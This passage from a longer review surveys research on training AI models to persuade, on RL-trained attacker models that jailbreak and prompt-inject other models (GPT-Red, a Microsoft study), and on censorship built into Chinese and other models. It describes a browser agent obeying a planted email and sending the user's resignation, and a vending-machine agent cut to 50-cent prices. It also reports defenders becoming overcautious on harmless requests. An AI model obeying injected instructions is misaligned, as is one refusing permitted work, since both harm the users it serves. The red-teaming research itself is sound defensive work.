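Most of what made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Overall, that version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

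The persuasion reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 points on the open-weight models. On the closed models, the share fell by 1.2 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, and neither drop was statistically significant. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the open-weight models and barely changed their persuasiveness. The evidence for a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is therefore strong for fact-heavy instructions and for the later GPT-4o, but modest for the reward model.

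False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its effect on opinion, if anything, fell slightly. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model which keeps producing claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

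If that is right, someone who trains a model for persuasion can spread falsehoods without meaning to. A safeguard that looks for instructions to deceive would miss this case, because the instruction was to give facts.

The researchers also estimated the combined effect of everything they had varied, by using a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness and then checking how far opinion had moved. It moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

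### What remained after a month

In the first experiment, the researchers asked some participants for their opinions again a month later. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 on one set of issues, and from 9.0 to 3.8 on another. About two-fifths of the change had lasted, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat.

Conversation lost most of its advantage over reading within a month. Some participants had only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o. It moved them 6.1 points at first, and the effect was still 3.0 points after a month. Conversation moved people almost three points more than the message at first, but only 0.2 points more after a month, which is well within the margin of error. This follow-up took place before the reward model existed, and the later experiments had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the two or three points that the reward model added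 would last a month.

### A smaller trial with the opposite ranking

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial in which supervised fine-tuning worked and preference training added no detectable effect. The 835 participants, all US residents, each read ten short texts on issues such as the size of the Supreme Court, the future of the penny and statehood for Washington, DC. They rated their agreement before and after each text.

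One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts by successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first version was trained to imitate pages from conspiracy websites. This was a form of safety removal, because the model the researchers downloaded still declined to write persuasively before this training, even though somebody had already weakened its refusals. The second version had further supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments, and the third was then trained with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO.

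With preferred argument a and rejected argument b, IPO minimizes

loss = ( log( p(a | x) / q(a | x) ) − log( p(b | x) / q(b | x) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two arguments, a and b, widens. IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2τ) and rises beyond that. If τ is 0.25, for example, the target gap is 2, and training pushes the ratio of a's probability to b's toward about 7.4 times its value in the reference model. This target is meant to keep the model from overfitting to a limited set of comparisons.

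| Texts | Readers | Average change of opinion (study's own scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |
| Llama, conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama, then persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama, then IPO | 176 | 0.185 |

Dalmiere and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Training on persuasive arguments improved on the conspiracy stage by d = 0.30, a modest but statistically clear gain. IPO added a further d = 0.03, which was not statistically clear. The effects also depended on what people believed beforehand, so a single average describes them only roughly.

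### Why the two trials may disagree

The two studies measured the effect of supervised training against different baselines. The British study compared the trained model with one that could already hold an ordinary conversation and had been instructed to persuade. The American study's baseline was a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, so some of what it then learned from the persuasive arguments may simply have been how to write a short argument again.

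The preference data differed even more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations like those it would later steer, and used it to judge replies that the persuading model had just written. Dalmiere and colleagues built their comparisons from the arguments their model had already been trained to imitate. They acknowledge that the model may have already learned most of what it could from those arguments. They also chose between training runs by using another model to judge whether the output was coherent, which would not have identified the most persuasive run.

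The format may matter too. The reward model could respond to each thing a person said during a conversation. IPO had to put everything it learned into one text, although the researchers adapted the texts to each reader's age, politics and personal values.

The American trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. Its figures are compatible with IPO having added up to 0.06 on the study's scale, nearly four-fifths of what the persuasive arguments added. In the British study, the reward model's gain of 2.32 points was roughly 0.15 standard deviations, judging by the standard errors. A simple trial needs about 700 people in each group to detect a difference that small four times out of five. The American trial had about 175, though averaging ten issues per person made each participant more informative. Dalmiere and colleagues note that finding no difference doesn't establish that there is none,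 and that they didn't preregister their plan.

The result for GPT-4 is harder to explain. Its texts moved people no further than neutral ones (d = −0.01), whereas a single short message by GPT-4o had moved British participants by six points, or about 0.4 standard deviations by the same rough conversion. Groups of 160 should have been able to detect an effect of that size. Dalmiere and colleagues point to earlier findings that general-purpose models persuade poorly without personalization or special instructions, but their GPT-4 texts had both. The difference must come from the texts, the issues or the measurement, and whatever caused it may also have affected the comparison between IPO and imitation.

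The two trials don't show that one method is generally better. The British evidence for the reward model is much stronger than the American evidence against IPO, and neither trial tested reinforcement learning on the persuading model with people as the audience.

### Persuaders trained on simulated people

Measuring human opinions is expensive, so other researchers train persuaders against language models that simulate the audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a simulated listener. The trained model shifted the listener's position about as well as much larger models did, and the skill carried over to other simulated listeners.

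The reward came from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how one side can influence a rational audience by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose buyers know that 30 per cent of a dealer's cars are good, and will buy a car only if it has at least an even chance of being good. They buy nothing if they learn no more than this, and the good 30 per cent if every car's quality is public. Now suppose the dealer adopts a test that passes all the good cars and three in seven of the bad ones, and truthfully tells buyers these pass rates. Sixty per cent of the cars pass, and half of those are good, so buyers take them all. The dealer sells twice as many cars as under full disclosure.

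In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade simulated people. Each simulated person had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. The training rewarded the model for the person's final decision and, after every turn, for any increase in how understood and how open the person felt. The researchers measured both feelings by asking the simulated person about them and reading the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

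In 120 new scenarios about matters such as health, money and work, the trained model won full agreement 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.8 per cent for a version rewarded only at the end of the conversation and 25.8 per cent for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided. Giving more weight to the turn-by-turn reward taught the model to elicit openness rather than agreement. The simulated people reported just as much openness at the end, but fully agreed only 30 per cent of the time.

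None of this work measures an effect on humans. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated listener changed its mind in a reasonable way, not to be persuaded themselves. Liu and colleagues write that transfer to human listeners remains an open question. Their results varied even between simulated listeners, from 45 per cent agreement with one model in that role to 75 per cent with another.

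Liu and colleagues' persuader learned to begin by asking about the other side's concerns, and did so in about 80 per cent of its opening messages. The closest equivalent in the British study, drawing people out before arguing, was the least effective of the eight strategies. The comparison is loose, because one set of conversations was about personal decisions and the other about politics, but it suggests that a tactic that works on a simulated person may fail on a real one. If training on simulated people did transfer to real ones, it would remove an outsider's largest expense, collecting thousands of human reactions.

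### From paid participants to real campaigns

Newer trials on people have begun to test conditions closer to ordinary life. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. In the study, GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus view of academic economists in three-round conversations with Americans. People would suspect a chatbot of the same bias if they knew it belonged to a political party or a foreign government, so its owner has a reason to hide the connection. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with human persuasion and with a placebo, which helps separate the effect of the argument from the effect of taking part.

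These results come from experiments with recruited participants. The British sample was not representative of the country, although weighting it by age, sex and education left the main results unchanged. A larger problem is that the strongest effects came from long conversations full of information, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations about politics without being paid. If a campaign got 2 per cent of the public to talk to its model and moved each of them by ten points, the public's average opinion would move by 0.2 points. That might matter in a very close vote, but moving people on an agreement scale may not change how they vote.

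When the study appeared in December 2025, AISI wrote that there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale, and that this might change. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users faces fewer obstacles. It doesn't have to find people willing to talk, and it could measure how their opinions shift from one conversation to the next, which is the kind of data a persuasion reward model needs.

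## Training attackers to test other models

Attacks on another language model are much easier to measure than persuasion, because a trainer can collect the target's responses as fast as computers can generate them. Developers use this in automated red-teaming, where they train one model to attack another.

Attacker models look mainly for two kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked the company's browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

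### Why people and fixed lists fall short

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and they don't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the same project, add that a model trained on a limited collection can learn to resist those particular attacks and stay vulnerable to others. (Wallace also led OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study.)

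A fixed list of attacks is a poor test for the same reason. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) and Yin, Geng and colleagues (*PISmith*, 2026) both found that published defences that had stopped nearly every attack on such lists mostly failed against attackers that adapted to them.

### How the loop works

The attacker receives a goal and writes a message, and the target responds. A judge, usually another language model, scores how fully the response meets the goal. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring messages, and the process repeats. Joint training also trains the target, using its failures as training data and rewarding it for resisting attacks.

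The judge gives each attack a score A from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward is A and the defender's is 1 − A, so the same score trains one model to break safeguards and the other to keep them. A defender trained only on this reward could earn the maximum by refusing every request, so the trainer mixes in harmless requests and rewards helpful answers to them.

The attacker and defender have to be fairly well matched for both to learn. With GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If one attack in a hundred succeeds and the trainer samples eight at a time, only about 8 per cent of groups contain a success. A defender that repels every attack also learns nothing.

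The attacker and defender may also both learn to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do it. The researchers scored such attempts zero. They also penalized the defender for switching out of English, which could have fooled the judge.

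### Small models as attackers

Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO to train open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also served as the judge. They used a different classifier for the final measurements, so the gains don't come simply from learning what GPT-4.1 scores highly. The table shows how often the attackers got GPT-4.1 to produce harmful content on a benchmark not used in training.

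| Attacker | Messages allowed | Success before training (per cent) | Success after training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | One | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Up to five | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | One | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Up to five | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | One | 0.5 | 71.0 |

The reasoning model improved most because it had almost never cooperated at first. Training overcame its tendency to identify the task as adversarial in its written reasoning and hold back.

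Removing a model's refusals did not substitute for training it to attack. After Russinovich and colleagues' GRPO method for removing refusals was applied to Qwen2.5 14B, the model's attacks succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time with one message and 55.0 per cent with several. The same model with its refusals intact did slightly better. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary for a good attacker but not sufficient. These figures support only the claim that it is not sufficient, since training for attack success evidently overcame the refusals as well.

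The 14-billion-parameter attacker also worked against models it had not encountered in training, succeeding 82 per cent of the time against Phi-4-mini, 86 per cent against Gemma 2 9B and 88.5 per cent against Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier attacker, which planned all its messages in advance, did worse against all three on this benchmark but better against two of them on requests similar to those in its training data. This suggests that responding to each reply helps most with unfamiliar goals.

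### What the defender gained and lost

The researchers then trained attackers jointly with a defender, Qwen2.5 7B. They compared the result with AdvGame, an earlier joint training method that uses a method related to DPO, and took the comparison figures from the AdvGame paper.

| Measure (per cent) | Before training | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
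| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 | 8.5 |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 10.3 |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

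The stronger attacker produced the safer defender on all four safety tests. The defender's knowledge, factual accuracy and reasoning hardly changed, but it became more cautious. It refused 11.2 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 0.8 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe compliance with these requests as still high, but a user with an innocent question would notice the difference.

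The gains held only partly against unfamiliar attacks. Almost a quarter of the jailbreaks in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had circulated online, still worked, probably because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests and the defender was rarely trained on others. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that automated attackers tend to be either varied or effective, rarely both. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

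All four safety tests are fixed lists, so they don't measure how the defender would cope with a new attacker trained specifically against it, a test that earlier defences failed.

The results also varied from run to run. Over three shorter runs of the full method, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When the attacker had no training of its own before the joint training, the average was 32.1 per cent and the standard deviation 16.9 points. The researchers explain that repelling weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so an untrained attacker soon falls behind. This explanation is plausible, but three runs with so much variation can't establish the size of the effect.

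### OpenAI's attackers and GPT-5.6

Large developers already use such attackers on their products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, covers automated red-teaming and further training of Gemini on attacks. In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker could try an attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. After it found a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI retrained the agent and gave the update to all Atlas users, but published no success rates.

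OpenAI did publish them for GPT-Red, a much larger attacker that it announced in July 2026. It started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used roughly as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once, which forces an attacker to look for the particular weaknesses of each. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues had seen attacks narrow, as the Microsoft team had.

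In a rerun of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had called human testers the most effective source of tailored attacks. Some of GPT-Red's lead came from practising on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test attacks first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red also had less training in long conversations, attacks involving images, and jailbreaks.

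OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, sent as chat messages | 0.05 per cent succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the rerun of the 2025 competition | Under 4 per cent succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent |

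The first figure, which OpenAI emphasized, comes from the least demanding test of generalization, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how an agent would usually encounter them. Still, the improvement over earlier models is large. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90 per cent of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model, and fewer than 23 per cent against GPT-5.6.

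Small failure rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, fifty attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05 per cent, an even chance of at least one success would take about 1,400 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the competition rerun left out the monitoring and other safeguards that surround the model in a product.

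Comparing successive releases can't isolate GPT-Red's effect, since OpenAI changed much else between them. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller model, where defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker was also learning than when it stayed fixed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, reports further rounds of testing with the company's newest internal attackers.

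### Who gains from a release

A model trained to attack other models works equally well for whoever runs it. A developer can retrain a hosted model once on the attacks that succeed, which protects everyone who uses it. An adversary needs only one attack that works, and nobody can make them report it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and work on new safeguards began, whereas a thief with the same model would have exploited them.

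None of these studies measured who would benefit from the release of an attacker's weights, but their results suggest that it would probably help adversaries more than developers, at least at first. Adversaries could use the attacker the same day, while each developer would need time to generate attacks, retrain its model and test it. The Microsoft attackers worked on models they hadn't been trained against, and GPT-Red's attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models, so products built on older models would be especially exposed. Small developers that can't afford to train an attacker would also benefit. The adversaries' advantage would shrink as developers trained against the released version. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious actors can't use its abilities.

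The arguments for and against releasing the training code are more evenly balanced. Anyone who uses the code still needs computing power, a judge and a target model to train against. A developer can train the attacker against its own model and read that model's private reasoning. An outsider must either send large numbers of attacks to a hosted model, where the provider may notice, or train against an open-weight model and hope that the attacks transfer. But code stays useful for longer than weights, because an adversary can use it to train a new attacker each time the target is updated.

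Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, said that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", according to The Next Web. That is true of GPT-Red, which had an enormous computing budget, but less true of the Microsoft attackers or the 4-billion-parameter attacker that Yin and colleagues trained, whose code they made public. Yin and colleagues also helped defenders by showing that none of the defences they tested combined strong resistance to attack with full usefulness on ordinary tasks.

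Publishing attack success rates favours defenders most clearly. Customers learn of the risk and the developer comes under pressure, while an adversary learns little except that an attack is possible. Publishing working attacks is riskier because someone with no skill can copy them. Bullwinkel and colleagues redacted parts of the examples they published. Sending working attacks privately to the developer gives it time to repair a hosted model, but for an open-weight model this protects only users who install a later version.

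## Aligning a model to a state's or an owner's line

Developers, and the states that can give them orders, control training from the start and have no safeguards to undo. Ball and Hackemann argue that some of them already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They distinguish this danger from ordinary misalignment, in which a system accidentally pursues the wrong goal, because here the system does what its controller wants and the danger comes from the controller's aims.

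Aligning a model to a state's or an owner's line harms users through censorship, which keeps information from them, and manipulation, which distorts the information they get. A chatbot censors if it won't discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and manipulates if it presents the government's version as settled fact. Manipulation is harder to detect because it looks like an ordinary answer.

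### A two-part test for misuse

Every alignment choice suppresses something, including the choice to withhold bomb-making instructions, so suppression alone can't define misuse. Ball and Hackemann call an application misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. They also call it misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions. They accept that some cases, such as where free speech ends and hate speech begins, will depend partly on the culture of the person judging.

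The human rights condition settles clear cases, such as a chatbot that hides a massacre. It is less useful when a government says it is protecting public order, because human rights law permits some restrictions on speech for that purpose. The condition about private interests may be too broad. A company that quietly trained its assistant to favour its own products would seem to meet it, though few people would call that censorship. Ball and Hackemann's test also doesn't cover a political slant that the developer never intended, because they are concerned with deliberate misuse.

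### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which a controller can shape a model.

| | Pre-training filtering | Preference training | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
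| Ease of changing | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Keyword filters and website blocklists can remove a particular event from the pre-training text, but removing a whole viewpoint takes a trained classifier. As with filtering for dangerous knowledge, the model never learns the removed material, which is why Ball and Hackemann call the effect fundamental.

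A provider that doesn't want to rely on annotators for preference training can write a set of principles for the model to learn from. To change the line, the provider then mostly edits that document instead of collecting new comparisons. The changes stay in the model's parameters until further training removes them.

At run time, the provider can add a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's question) or block answers with a separate classifier. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

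A state without access to any of these stages can still influence models, including those of developers it has no power over, by filling the web with its own account. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links state-controlled media in training text to what models write. In two audits, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English.

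### What China's rules require

China is the best-documented case. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. The same article forbids advocating terrorism and promoting ethnic hatred, so providers must pursue both widely shared safety aims and political ones. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the fault through measures such as retraining the model ("model optimization training").

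A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. It requires a provider to check a sample of a website's text before collecting any. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect text from that site. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every item of safety data.

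The standard also requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. This applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so a provider can't comply just by adding a filter to an untrained model. The provider must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and must answer all others. If a question is sensitive but not obviously extreme, the provider can satisfy both rules by having the model repeat the official position, whereas a refusal would break the rule on answering and a frank answer might break the rule on content.

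Ball and Hackemann, citing a 2024 account by Lin, report that China's internet regulator requires providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Official documents confirm that such collections exist but not these sizes. A technical document from February 2024 that preceded the standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has separate sections on test questions and questions to refuse. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarizes the standard, says that providers need a minimum of only 500 questions to refuse, and that assessors test 300 of these and expect the model to refuse 95 per cent correctly. The larger figures may describe what companies prepare in practice.

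The standard suggests that providers use the questions in their test question bank to optimize the model and then test it again.

The government also enforces these rules. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu describe a 2025 enforcement campaign, after which the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had gotten better at blocking politically sensitive content. The regulator's reports mention data and filters, but not preference training.

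### Refusals and official answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for most models. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10, while the five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. General caution or weaker technology can't explain the whole gap, because the Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions. Chinese-language training text can't explain the whole gap either, because switching to English reduced refusals by much less than the difference between the two groups of models.

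Chinese models were also more often completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government between requests.

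| Requests refused, in English (per cent) | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Chinese models refused most often when asked to help people organize. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilize support for the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests merely to express support. Earlier research found a similar pattern in the censorship of Chinese social media, which targeted collective action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone, so they were less selective than those censors. The American figures suggest that a model may also refuse partly because political organizing in China could endanger the user.

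Counting refusals misses much of the control over a model's answers, because a model can also deflect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 percentage points smaller than in English. But 23 per cent of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English.

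*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) followed Alibaba's Qwen models over three generations. The first generation refused 6 per cent of sensitive questions in Chinese, the second 25 per cent and the third none, while a score for following the official narrative rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. One would expect this if providers had to answer more questions without departing from the official line. Frank used just 16 questions and a single AI judge, so the result is only suggestive.

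### From answers back to training

None of these measurements shows how the companies trained their models. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predates the 2023 measures, refused least, but its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the behaviour they measured comes from pre-training, later training or filters around the model.

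DeepSeek's R1 gives more direct evidence, because anyone can download it and run it without the company's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these questions it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock answer favourable to China (97.3 per cent) or a refusal (2.7 per cent). The censorship is therefore in the model's parameters. The missing reasoning suggests that DeepSeek trained the model on prepared answers, but the researchers could not check this without the training data.

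DeepSeek's own service adds further controls. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) states that R1 went through RLHF "under state-mandated constraints". That is likely given the rules, but one can't tell from the model's answers whether RLHF, supervised fine-tuning or both produced the censorship.

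A model may favor a state's position even if its developer never chose that position. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but 0.06 when it was written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also searched 740,000 web documents and found that passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. The model may have learned the position from text like this, and Nvidia's use of some training data generated by Chinese models may also have contributed.

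### Grok and the system prompt

Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private owner is Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Grok's tone soon changed, and it began to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to Musk's political agenda. xAI said at the time that the change behind the claims was unauthorized.

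By their own account, the shifts in Grok's politics apparently came from changes to the system prompt, not retraining. They are therefore evidence that whoever controls a running service can alter its politics quickly and cheaply. The shifts could have happened even if RLHF and DPO didn't exist, so they aren't evidence that anyone misused either method.

This kind of control can also be crude. Some of the updates, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll. A provider can withdraw an instruction as easily as it added it, but it can't remove a slant in the parameters from copies that people have already downloaded.

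### Retraining as a way out of censorship

Anyone who can remove a model's safety training can try to remove its political training too. The clearest documented example is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained and released for download. According to eWeek, experts first identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor. The Decoder reports that the company then gathered 40,000 prompts, in several languages, that had triggered censored answers. In eWeek's example, a user asks how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while the retrained version discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

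Perplexity used human annotators and AI judges to test the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples. It reported that the model answered fully and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before, but these results come from the company's own tests. The new answers may well be more accurate than the old ones, but Perplexity hasn't disclosed exactly where they came from, so users still can't see the editorial choices behind them.

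Removing a model's refusals without supplying new answers does less to change its political line. Ko tested a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that somebody had edited to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. The original model refused 23 of the 27 times it was asked about 1989, and the edited version never refused. The edited version also agreed less often with Beijing's position overall, but it still usually affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability fell from 0.92 to 0.77 in traditional characters, from 1.00 to 0.98 in simplified characters and from 0.90 to 0.80 in English.

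Frank instead tried removing a direction associated with political sensitivity, and reports that three of four models then answered accurately. But accurate answers from those three rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the direction was entangled with factual knowledge, and after its removal 39 per cent of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

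Rewording a question can also get round censorship without retraining. An automated search for alternative wordings obtained help in 74.5 per cent of the cases where the Chinese models studied by Liu and colleagues had first refused in English. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get past internet censorship. They argue for continuing alignment research anyway, because models without safeguards would also help criminals and could harm vulnerable users. Resisting censorship and preventing misuse do conflict, since tamper resistance that reliably preserved refusals to help with weapons would also have kept Perplexity from retraining R1.

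### Bans and legal limits

A state that wants to censor AI has reason to use both bans and alignment, because a ban removes the alternatives and alignment shapes the product that people use instead. Ball and Hackemann, with China as the example, raise the objection that a government could simply ban the models it dislikes, but they give no direct reply. The Chinese measures provide one, since they let the regulator have foreign services that break the rules blocked and also set rules for domestic providers.

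Another objection, that courts and constitutions prevent such abuse in democracies, is stronger for governments than for private owners. Ball and Hackemann agree that the European Union's rules on digital services and AI help, but point out that these rules depend on a strong rule of law and on the ability to enforce them, including against foreign companies. In the United States, they expect the constitution to stop the government from imposing a political line by law. However, its protection of free speech might also shield an owner who imposes one on their own model.

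### Audits, benchmarks and competition

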